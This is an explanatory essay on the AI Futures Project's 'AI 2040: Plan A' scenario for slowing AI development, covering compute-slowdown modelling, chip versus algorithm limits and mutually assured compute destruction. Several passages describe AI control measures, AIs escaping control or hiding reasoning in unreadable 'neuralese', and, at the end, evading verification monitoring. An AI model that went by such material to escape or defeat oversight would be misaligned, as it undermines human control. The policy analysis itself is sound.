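# Open Questions in the AI Futures Project's Plan A

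## What Plan A proposes and what its authors left open

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a policy scenario that the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit research group, published on 9 July 2026. It describes year by year how the United States and China could agree to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) and hold off superintelligence until 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, and in the story it would otherwise have arrived around 2030. The group's launch announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. A day later the group posted *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a list of what it had not worked out. Some of these gaps are details, but others bear on whether the plan would work at all.

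The group became known for *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025 in which companies automate AI research in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. It spread further than its writers expected, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director and a former OpenAI researcher, told Lawfare that they decided to build on its success with another big scenario. The new scenario has six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, as Hamamoto, a consultant in Japan, notes in a long guide to the scenario, *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), though press coverage leads with Kokotajlo. Dean led the work on verification and on the models of computing power and the economy. Halstead led the modelling of secret AI projects, and Lifland managed the work and wrote several of the supplements,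 the technical documents that accompany the story. The blogger Scott Alexander contributed some of the writing but is not a co-author.

A member of the group wrote the follow-up post in the first person singular, so the rest of the team may not share some of its opinions, such as a firm expectation of explosive economic growth.

### The terms the plan depends on

Compute is the processing power of AI chips. Plan A measures it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Companies use compute for training and inference. Training creates or improves a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Mostly the same chips can do both, so a government that wants to stop training without shutting down AI services needs a way to tell from outside which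 one a data centre is doing.

AI can become more capable through more compute or through software progress, meaning improvements in algorithms, data and training methods that give more capability from the same chips. Somebody has to manufacture, house and power chips, but an algorithm is an idea that anyone can use once they learn it.

An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that occurs when AI systems take over the research that improves AI. The AI Futures Project uses milestones to mark progress toward it, and Kokotajlo (2026) defines two of them in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

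The authors worry most about how quickly one follows the other. Hamamoto reports that in the branch of the scenario where nobody slows down, the Automated Coder arrives in early 2030 and AI software research runs at 5 times its present speed. By late 2030, with top-expert AI, it runs at 250 times, and by early 2031, with superintelligence, at 10,000 times. A year of research at today's pace would take about a day and a half at 250 times the speed, and less than an hour at 10,000 times. These multipliers come from the authors' own modelling, and nobody has observed anything like them, but they explain why the group thinks ordinary lawmaking could not keep up. Larsen told Axios, for its *First look* at the scenario, that the aim is to spread the same development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

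The 2030 date reflects Larsen's forecast rather than a consensus. When the project began, he gave roughly even odds that AI would have fully automated AI research by that year. Kokotajlo expects this to happen sooner, and in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. If he is right, the story starts too late, because its governments do not act until 2029.

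### The story from 2027 to 2040

The AI Futures Project has kept revising Plan A since its launch. Unless another source is given, the figures here are from the version Hamamoto read on 4 October 2026. All the events in Plan A are fictional.

In 2027 Congress passes an AI transparency law that changes little. In 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. In 2029 the president proposes that the United States and China stop racing, and China accepts. China's government shares the US government's fears about unrest, lost jobs and AI that escapes control. Alexander points out in his launch-day essay, *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), that China is also behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. He acknowledges that the authors simply stipulate a wise America, while they have every other country behave as it plausibly would, which includes cheating.

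The first year of the deal is deliberately crude. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their holdings, as do chip factories and other suppliers. Within a year the count covers every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a world stock of around 280 million. Each country sends inspectors to the other's sites, and by the end of the year each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute. (Alexander's essay gives a slightly different figure, with 98.5 percent of existing chips located and 1.5 percent missing.) Meanwhile, all new training runs stop. Inference continues, and technicians fit the data centres with devices to verify that no training is going on. Most other countries then join, and the states that run the agreement become the Consortium.

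Research resumes in 2030. The AI Futures Project adds in its follow-up post that the Consortium must first be confident that thieves cannot steal model weights; otherwise the pause would continue. Four principles govern the research once it resumes.

The Consortium *buys time*, slowing down whenever that is needed for high confidence in safety. It imposes *total research transparency*, so that nearly all frontier AI research is open to everyone while customers' use of AI stays private. Companies would disclose "everything but the model weights," Kokotajlo told Axios. Rival companies and outside auditors could then spot a dangerous training method, and it would be hard to build a model that is secretly loyal to its maker. The Consortium also *diffuses AI broadly*. With the algorithms public and the leaders held back, dozens of companies in many countries catch up, so no firm or government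 alone holds the most powerful systems. The last principle is *reversibility*. AI should improve mainly through more compute and not through cleverer algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm.

Transparency conflicts with reversibility because published research is available to everyone, including anybody who runs a secret project with hidden chips. Plan A would therefore keep algorithmic progress slow and let compute grow, since a secret project can copy a published method but not a thousand monitored data centres. Whether this works depends on what kind of algorithms researchers discover. In the follow-up post, the AI Futures Project asks, but does not yet answer, how to encourage methods that work well only at large scale. Such methods would help the legal projects but be of little use to a small hidden one.

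In Plan A, the world's compute grows to 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, more than 200 times the stock that the 2029 declarations imply. AI and robots transform the economy over the same years. Under the arrangement, the compute hardware would be destroyed if the deal collapsed.

In 2035 AI matches or beats top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops making it more capable. The reason for stopping there depends on the difference between control and alignment. Control means that people keep AI systems in guarded data centres, have other companies' AIs watch everything they do, send anything suspicious to human reviewers and constantly test the defences. It can work even if the AIs would escape if they could. Alignment means that an AI's goals match what people intend, so nobody needs to guard it. Astral Codex Ten gives the plainest statement of the argument, which is that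 control might hold AIs at the level of top human experts but would not hold a superintelligence, so the world should use the expert-level AIs to solve alignment before it builds a superintelligence.

That takes the rest of the decade. The chapter for 2038 is titled "AI Alignment Is Now a Science," and the one for 2039 is "Beginning to Trust AIs." In 2040 regulators loosen their limits. People hand over more and more institutions and equipment to AIs, until humans could no longer shut the whole system down, and a careful advance to superintelligence begins. In Alexander's account, the AIs take over only the last-resort powers, such as the final say over nuclear weapons, while human governments keep making policy.

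The year in the title is flexible. Alexander writes that superintelligence follows soon after the handover only for the sake of the narrative, and that if the aligned AIs asked for time until 2100, people should give it to them. But the authors don't think the handover itself can be delayed by much. The agreement may break down, a secret project may make progress on its hidden chips, and better technology may eventually make it possible to train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's hardware. Each of these becomes more likely with time, and together they leave the Consortium perhaps a decade or two.

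### Why the authors wrote a story

Unusually for a policy proposal, Plan A is written as ninety pages of invented history. The AI Futures Project chose this format because of a test it calls "scenario scrutiny": trying to write a detailed and plausible story in which a proposal succeeds. It argues that most AI policy proposals fail this test because they turn out to be messier than their supporters admitted, or less likely to work. It likewise argues that supporters of competing plans describe them abstractly, to fit many possible futures, and so never have to face the trade-offs in any particular one.

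The list of open questions is decent evidence that writing a policy as a detailed story exposes gaps in it. Plan A relies on cap and trade, a fixed total of permits that companies can buy and sell, to limit the growth of both chips and robots. Chips are straightforward to cap because engineers can compare them by the number of calculations they perform per second. Robots have no obvious unit, and a policy paper that merely recommended "limits on robot production" could have left that problem unnoticed. The story also has rules against AI that is too persuasive, and when the authors tried to write them down, they could not say exactly how helping someone learn differs from persuading them.

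A story is much weaker evidence that a plan would succeed, because its writers choose the assumptions and each added detail makes the whole less probable, even as it makes it more vivid. The authors know this, and the five who gave figures put the chance that Plan A happens at between 3 and 15 percent. A single storyline also obscures other ways events could go. The main story leaves the major American AI laboratories in private hands, and a different choice there could change most of what follows. One reader commented under the AI Futures Project's announcement that the plan leaves out a US government takeover of the AI companies, although the political motives for one would be strong. That is not quite fair, since one of the rejected alternatives merges the major American laboratories into a project under the president. To address the limits of a single story, the follow-up post proposes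 that other people write more of them, with different assumptions.

### The open questions

The post sorts its suggestions under six headings.

| Group | What the author would like people to do |
|---|---|
| Rival scenarios | Write equally detailed stories for other plans, such as an indefinite halt, American regulation before any treaty, arms control for AI chips, or one international AI project; write variants of Plan A that change an assumption |
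| Covert projects | Find early steps that would make secret AI programmes harder; learn whether it will be possible to tell early on if weight theft is preventable; limit what a project can gain by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one; estimate how much less compute slows AI research |
| US governance | Design a regulator that industry cannot capture; propose ways to make government in general work better |
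| Verification | Build equipment that restricts a data centre to inference; speed up lie detectors and audits that protect privacy |
| Economics | Improve on the group's own growth model; estimate how fast robots could multiply; model the AI industry under different plans |
| Remaining details | Set standards for AI persuasion; plan $100 trillion of defence spending; find a workable cap on robots; decide whether to limit AI weapons; study why agreements decay, how the Chinese Communist Party would view this one, and how software progress happens |

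The group has studied some of these questions more thoroughly than others. It has a quantitative model of covert projects with stated uncertainty, although its members had different intuitions while they wrote it. The author admits that American government lies further outside the team's expertise. On economics, the author also admits that "we aren't economists" and that the team had time only for a scrappy model. On 5 August 2026 the group published tentative proposals for regulating AI inside the United States. It wrote that it may be better to start there and aim for an international agreement afterwards, whereas the scenario puts the international agreement first.

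The AI Futures Project warns near the top of the post that many of the proposals matter only in something like a Plan A world, where governments have already greatly slowed the intelligence explosion. The $100 trillion defence plan, for example, is for the mid-2030s, and without a slowdown there would be no time to spend the money. Given the authors' own odds for Plan A, such work will probably never be used. Other proposals would be useful before a slowdown or without one. Anyone who wants to regulate chips, with or without China, has reason to find out how strongly research speed depends on compute. Equipment that can verify what a data centre is doing takes time to build, and negotiators would want it before they signed anything. The author also says that better economic models would help if AI progress turned out to be slow by itself. Some of the answers could even change the odds of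 Plan A, since a president is more likely to propose a deal that experts believe they can check.

At the end of the post, the group said it was considering "relatively significant monetary prizes" for useful follow-up research, including progress on any of these questions. It named no amounts, rules or dates, and no such prize appears to have opened by early December 2026.

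## How much less compute slows AI progress

Plan A slows AI mainly by controlling compute, so much of the plan depends on how much a cut in compute would slow progress. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times less research compute would make the intelligence explosion 6 times slower, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 3.5 and 8. Research compute is all the compute an AI company uses to improve its models, which includes experiments to find better software, automated researchers, and training runs for new frontier models. It doesn't include chips that serve customers.

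The simplest way to extend the estimate to other cuts is a power law, in which the slowdown equals the size of the cut raised to a fixed exponent. The estimate that a tenfold cut slows progress about sixfold gives an exponent of 0.78, because 10^0.78 is about 6.

| Cut in research compute | Central slowdown | Range implied by the 80 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 to 1.9 |
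| 5 times | 3.5 times | 2.4 to 4.3 |
| 10 times | 6 times | 3.5 to 8 |
| 100 times | 36 times | 12 to 64 |

Takeoff is the period from AI that automates coding to AI far beyond human ability, and it lasts about a year in the branch of the scenario where nobody slows down. A tenfold cut in compute would stretch it to six years, and a hundredfold cut to between 12 and 64 years. That range is wide, given that Plan A assumes perhaps a decade or two before the agreement breaks down or somebody gets around it.

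The estimate comes from a model, since nobody has cut a frontier laboratory's compute tenfold to measure the effect. Laying out the model's steps makes its weak points easier to see.

### Where the factor of six comes from

The group started from its own simulation of AI progress, the AI Futures Model, which measures capability in effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. If new algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice the effective compute. Forecasters have used this measure for years. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* describes a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that used it, and later models that added the effect of AI speeding up AI research.

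A sudden cut causes trouble for the usual version of this calculation, which multiplies all the training compute a company has ever used by its current software efficiency. If the modeller cuts that historical total tenfold, the company's best model gets worse overnight, although nobody has deleted its weights. If the modeller leaves the total alone, every new algorithm improves training runs that finished years ago, and the cut hardly matters. The group therefore lets effective compute build up year by year. Write E for the effective compute accumulated so far, T for the training compute used per year, and S for software efficiency:

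yearly addition to E = T × S

rate of AI progress = T × S / E

A tenfold cut in T immediately makes progress ten times slower. Progress then partly recovers because software is now improving faster than E is growing, so each year's training adds proportionally more. The recovery continues until E and S grow at the same rate.

Software also improves more slowly after the cut, because there is less compute for experiments. Its growth rate is R / S^β, where R is research effort and β describes how much harder new improvements become once researchers have found the easy ones. Suppose the tenfold cut reduces research effort by a factor r. At any given level of capability, the project with fewer chips needs better software than its rival had at the same level, and better software is harder to improve further. Solving for the overall slowdown N gives:

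N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If ideas never get harder to find, β is zero and the slowdown is r. If they get harder very quickly, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. To take made-up values, if r = 4, the slowdown is 4.7 when β is 0.2, 6.3 when β is 1, and 8 when β is 3.

The group polled AI researchers to estimate r. It estimates that ten times more experiment compute currently gives about 2.5 times more research effort. Putting 2.5 into the formula with β = 1 gives a slowdown by a factor of only 5. But r should rise during takeoff, when AI labour is plentiful and experiments become the bottleneck. The group's simulations fit this pattern. A compute cut two years before the Automated Coder slows progress by a factor of about 5, and cuts during takeoff slow it by a factor of between 5.2 and about 6.

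The factor of six comes from comparing two cases in which compute and labour are frozen at the start, one at the full level and the other at a tenth of it. In a real race, companies would keep buying chips, so the slowdown relative to that race would be somewhat larger. The difference is small if takeoff lasts a year and large if it lasts five.

Freezing compute without cutting it can also delay AI progress, but mostly if it happens early. In one run with Kokotajlo's parameters, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 by default. Halting the growth of experiment and training compute at the start of 2027 delays it to 2039. Halting growth at the start of 2029, the year governments first act in Plan A, delays it only to March 2031. The later freeze still lengthens takeoff from 1.3 years to about four.

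### Where the power law may fail

Under the power law, equal proportional cuts in compute always slow progress by the same factor. That is plausible near a tenfold total cut, the case the group simulated. With a hundredfold cut, a project may be unable to run any experiment close to frontier size, and progress could slow by much more than a factor of 36. The range of 12 to 64 doesn't account for this because it comes only from squaring the ends of the original interval.

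The model also cuts compute for experiments, automated researchers and training runs by the same proportion. A laboratory that could choose would move its remaining chips to wherever they helped most, so its progress would slow less. Another simplification makes the model underestimate the slowdown. The model treats AI development as one continuous training run, but companies sometimes have to start again from scratch, for instance to change an AI system's architecture, and this would take much longer with a tenth of the chips. The group thinks a real cut would, if anything, slow progress more than its model suggests.

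The power law leaves out waiting time that doesn't depend on compute. For example, if an experiment takes a week because people need time to use a product, fewer chips won't make that week longer. If such waiting made up a fifth of takeoff, a tenfold cut in compute would make takeoff 0.2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5 times as long. If it made up half, takeoff would be 3.5 times as long, which is the bottom of the group's interval. Waiting also limits how much extra chips can speed up progress, which affects how dangerous the compute accumulated under Plan A would be.

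### Whether research labour can replace compute

Economists analyze this question using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a firm replaces one input with another when their relative price changes. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by designing them more carefully. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits progress. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

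People long argued about how much reduced compute would slow AI progress with very little data, and borrowed an estimate of how far machines replace workers in manufacturing plants. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1 between compute and scientists, and proposed checking that against the share of research spending that goes to compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first serious attempt to measure the elasticity at AI companies. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 consists of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and labour should be substitutes. Their basic model gave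 an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that the two are highly substitutable.

They then changed one assumption. Useful experiments may have to grow as frontier models do, so progress may depend on how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages. With the same 27 observations, this model gave an elasticity of -0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

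The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Companies bought more chips over these years largely because bigger models worked better, but the first model's regression cannot distinguish this from replacing people with cheap compute.

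The method also assumes that companies divide their money efficiently between people and chips. One reader of an earlier version doubted this, guessing that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. Yet the company spends more on chips than on people. If those guesses are right, its ratio of chip spending to spending on people is nine times what the simplest version of the theory implies.

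Later work has not resolved the conflict. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that a need for experiments could slow AI progress but does not model this. The AI Futures Model takes a middle position, in which unlimited coding labour could multiply research effort by up to about 15 with compute held fixed. The group's 90 percent interval for that ceiling is about 2 to 200, so the estimate is very uncertain.

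The elasticity matters less for Plan A than one might expect if all research compute is cut equally. Automated researchers also run on chips, so once they do nearly all the work, a tenfold cut removes nine tenths of the labour as well as nine tenths of the experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's basic model, the combined input then falls tenfold whatever the elasticity is.

Whether research labour and experiments are complements or substitutes matters a great deal when a rule restricts only one of them. In the first year of Plan A's deal, training stops but inference, which runs automated researchers, continues. If labour and experiments are complements, AIs that can think about research but not test their ideas will make little progress. If they are substitutes, the AIs could make progress without experiments, so inspectors would have to monitor what the AIs are thinking about.

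The elasticity also affects whether an explosion would happen at all. Whitfill and Wu show that when compute and labour are complements and the stock of chips is fixed, software can improve explosively only if each discovery makes the next one easier. They find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

### How fast software is improving now

The AI Futures Project says most of the uncertainty in its factor of six comes from the current rate of software progress, which helps to estimate β. If software has been improving quickly relative to the growth in research effort, good ideas are running out slowly, so β is small and a cut in compute slows takeoff less.

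Estimates differ widely. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put software progress at about 3.5 times a year. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, using the length of the tasks each could complete. The AI Futures Project's derivation uses a figure of perhaps ten times a year. At 3.5 times a year, better software would make up for a tenfold loss of training chips in under two years, and at ten times a year it would take one. (Software would not really keep up either pace after such a cut, because the experiments behind it need chips too.)

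Whitfill and colleagues also argue that the length of task AI can handle grows in proportion to compute, so if compute grew half as fast, task length would too. Their theory attributes software progress to spending on compute and rules out an explosion driven by software alone. It is useful for judging a slowdown in ordinary times, but it assumes that the situation Plan A is designed for won't happen.

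On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. Pachocki argues that developers should adopt it as a shared yardstick. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

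METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Loss falls both when a company uses more compute and when it uses compute better, and the curve alone doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't show that software is improving seven times as fast. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks that efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. *gw's Shortform* (2026) instead suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, it got the gains from two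 years of ordinary research and unused compute all at once. If so, the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up, and the long-run rate of software progress may have changed much less.

Pretraining loss also misses much of a model's capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a matching curve for Anthropic and pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a break in the trend of OpenAI's loss that does not appear in two capability indices.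 METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use a longer output.

A similar dispute concerns whether AI is already speeding up its own development. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's November assessment of Anthropic as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is close, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with compute held fixed. On the other side, a later comment in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) responds to the same assessment. It argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled similarly in late 2025. It attributes each speedup to a single boost from reinforcement learning, and argues that coding agents can't explain OpenAI's because they were not yet good enough.

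The two accounts have different implications for the factor of six. A one-off boost is weak evidence about how quickly ideas run out. But if labs achieved a lasting rise in software progress without a matching rise in research effort, β would be smaller, and limiting compute would slow AI progress less.

### Large experiments and algorithms that need scale

Plan A would let compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress, and one way to do that is to ban the largest experiments. The AI Futures Project does not know how much such a ban would slow software progress. It says that if the effect is small, governments may need a different measure, such as a limit on total compute.

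How much less compute slows AI progress depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, if researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of frontier size, the same chips provide a thousand times as many useful experiments. A laboratory banned from large runs would then lose little except the ability to confirm its results at full scale. It would lose a great deal if methods often behave differently at scale.

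Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a way to test whether past algorithmic improvements depend on scale. The test adds known improvements to a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion, and measures how much more compute the model would need to reach the same loss without each one. A small laboratory could have found the improvements that already show a large gain at this size, while those that show almost none but help a great deal in a frontier model are scale-dependent.

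Readers disagree about how much algorithmic progress is the scale-dependent kind, which Plan A aims to encourage. In the discussion thread *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter put it at about 90 percent, and another replied that this was overstated. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commenter defending the group's modelling said that sudden architectural breakthroughs that work with far less than frontier compute have been rare. For example, people have long tried to copy the brain's design, so far without success.

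A low historical rate is only partly reassuring. The best-funded researchers have had little reason to look for methods that work on small machines, because they could buy bigger ones, but a secret project would have a strong reason to look. It may also need only one discovery. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier companies occasionally find improvements worth about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. If such an improvement worked at small scale, it would offset a tenfold cut in the compute available for the project's training runs.

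To steer research toward scale-dependent methods, regulators would need a test they could apply before publication. Researchers could run a new method at three or four sizes and plot how the gain changes. A gain that grows with size would favour the legal projects, while a constant or shrinking gain would help everybody. Chip designers could increase the legal projects' advantage by designing hardware and frontier software together, so that the software ran badly on older chips. But if the trend is clear enough at small sizes for a regulator to approve the method, researchers could also find the method without large experiments, so the better the test works, the less a ban on those experiments would slow research.

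### Experiments that would narrow the range

The most direct test would vary compute at random and measure what researchers achieve with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that laboratories give their teams randomised amounts of labour and experimental compute, but notes that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents in place of human researchers. The cheapest option of the three would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

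AI agents are good subjects for this experiment because Plan A depends on predicting how fast they work. A laboratory could give many identical teams of agents the same task, such as lowering a model's loss on a fixed training budget, and assign each team a full, a third, a tenth or a thirtieth of the normal compute for experiments. Researchers could then calculate r from the results without guessing wages or chip prices. To test a ban on large experiments, the laboratory could give other teams the full amount of compute but cap the size of any single run. It should then test every team's discoveries at several model sizes to see which depend on scale.

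An experiment that lasts a few months can't measure β, because ideas get harder to find over years. To measure it, a laboratory could train new models using its methods from 2023, 2024 and 2025 as well as its current ones, at several sizes and with equal compute. The gaps between the results would show how fast its software had improved, and its records would show how much research effort that took. If the AI Futures Project is right about where its uncertainty comes from, this comparison would narrow the range of 3.5 to 8 more than the trial with agents would.

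## Whether to limit chips or algorithms

Governments can slow AI by limiting chips or algorithms, and Plan A limits algorithms. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, leans towards limiting chips first. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he argues that the extra compute allowed by Plan A would make a breakdown of the agreement far more dangerous. The AI Futures Project calls his criticism constructive in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, and Kokotajlo has said that he would be very happy with a version of the plan that limits chips instead.

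### Why Plan A lets compute grow

Plan A favours compute partly because growth in compute is reversible. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo adds that AI systems found to be improving themselves would be harder to stop if their abilities came from better algorithms. The AI Futures Project says another of its main reasons for relying on compute is the risk of leaks to secret projects.

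Kokotajlo also thinks that adding compute is the safer way to make AI more capable. He suspects that misalignment comes mostly from new kinds of AI, which may break existing alignment and control methods, and much less from bigger versions of a familiar kind. Extra compute would also let companies use safety measures that make AI less efficient. For example, today's models reason in a chain of thought, written text that people can read. Future models may reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read, because it is more efficient. With enough compute, companies could keep models reasoning in text even if that took ten times as much.

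This argument is strongest in the early 2030s. In Plan A, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, so the world could make up for a tenfold increase in the compute needed in about 17 months. From 2034, compute grows only 1.3-fold to twofold a year, and making up for the same increase would take between three and ten years.

But algorithms are harder to govern than chips. Plan A expects companies to invest less in new algorithms if they have to publish them, but a commenter under the group's announcement reports that Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, has accepted that regulators would have to do most of the work of slowing algorithmic progress. Regulators would need to judge methods case by case. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which lets an AI keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators approve, but American regulators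 are alarmed, and the two presidents argue until they agree to a ban.

Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement describes how such a case might go. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and academics notice that its model seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a slightly better product. The commenter doubts that governments could slow progress more than twofold this way, but is much more confident that they could control chips and the machines that make them. Alexander's launch essay for Astral Codex Ten also argues, in defence of Plan A, that chips can be controlled because the companies and factories that supply them are all in the United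 States, China or countries under their close influence. But if chips are that easy to control, they are also easier to limit.

### How fast progress would be after a breakdown

Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder, which represents compute, to study it. He uses the growth rates in one of Plan A's supplements to calculate that the world would have about 100 times more compute by 2033 and another 100 times more by 2040. He assumes each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so if the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 5² = 25 times faster than without a deal. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which he rounds to 600.

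The AI Futures Project's central estimate is 6 rather than 5, which raises the results to 36 times in 2033 and about 1,300 times in 2040. The table shows how this changes an explosion that would otherwise last a year.

| Growth in compute before the breakdown | At 5 times per tenfold | At 6 times per tenfold | At 6 times, if 5 percent of the year is fixed waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 73 days | 61 days | 76 days |
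| 100 times (2033) | 15 days | 10 days | 28 days |
| 10,000 times (2040) | 14 hours | 7 hours | 19 days |

The figures in hours are not credible, because they extrapolate from an estimate for a tenfold change to a ten-thousandfold one and leave out waiting that compute can't shorten. The last column includes 18 days of such waiting, so its figures can't fall below that, but 18 days is still far too short for governments to negotiate a new agreement. Kokotajlo guesses that in 2033 a year might shrink to about a month.

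Compute might also grow more slowly than Plan A assumes. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth will fall from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. That forecast measures compute by the electricity it uses, which understates growth because newer chips do more computation per watt. If compute only doubled each year from 2030 to 2033, it would grow eightfold, and an explosion would be about 5 times faster instead of 36 times.

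Published algorithms, like compute, could help start an intelligence explosion. The Consortium would ban the use of those it judged too dangerous, but a government that broke the deal could immediately use them all. More companies and countries would also have enough chips and software to start an explosion. Davidson worries that this would make the pause unstable, because a government that feared a rival was secretly trying to start one would be tempted to do so first.

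How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without the plan. As Davidson points out, if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, building all that compute could create the danger the plan is meant to avoid.

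### How mutually assured compute destruction works

The authors knew about this problem, and their answer is mutually assured compute destruction. It is meant to return the world to roughly its position before the deal if the deal collapses, and it would work as follows:

1. Each side builds its new data centres in a country where its rival can easily reach them. In the scenario, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada.
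2. Engineers design the new chips to run only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from the rival.
3. If one side starts an intelligence explosion, or stops letting others see its research, the other side can cut off the messages and seize or destroy the data centres. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy their own chips rather than let an enemy capture them.
4. The first side does the same in return. Both then fall back on chips they have kept in "cold storage", which match what each had before the deal.

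Kokotajlo thinks either the foreign sites or the messages might be enough, but he recommends both. A government may suspect that somebody can hack the chips, but troops are harder to fool. The foreign sites are also meant to prevent a wider war. If China had to fire missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, the conflict could easily escalate.

Plan A has governments agree to make their own data centres vulnerable to sabotage. This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an earlier proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. That proposal, however, relies on data centres already being easy to sabotage.

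The host countries would need a say too. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient geography rather than as sovereign states. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could take their place, and that hosts would gain real power because they could destroy the data centres too. One reader points out that Mongolia's whole grid supplies only about 2 gigawatts. The AI Futures Project answers that builders would add new power stations alongside the data centres.

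### Whether the threat would work

Davidson doubts that governments would detect a breach quickly enough. A country that planned to cheat could first undermine the monitoring equipment, then start an intelligence explosion in secret and keep copying the results to a safe place. Even if its rival found out after a few days and destroyed the data centres, the cheating country would start the next race with a large lead. It could also have millions of expert-level AIs look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests that developers everywhere train AIs to refuse such work, but he admits that people need to study the same weaknesses to strengthen the monitoring.

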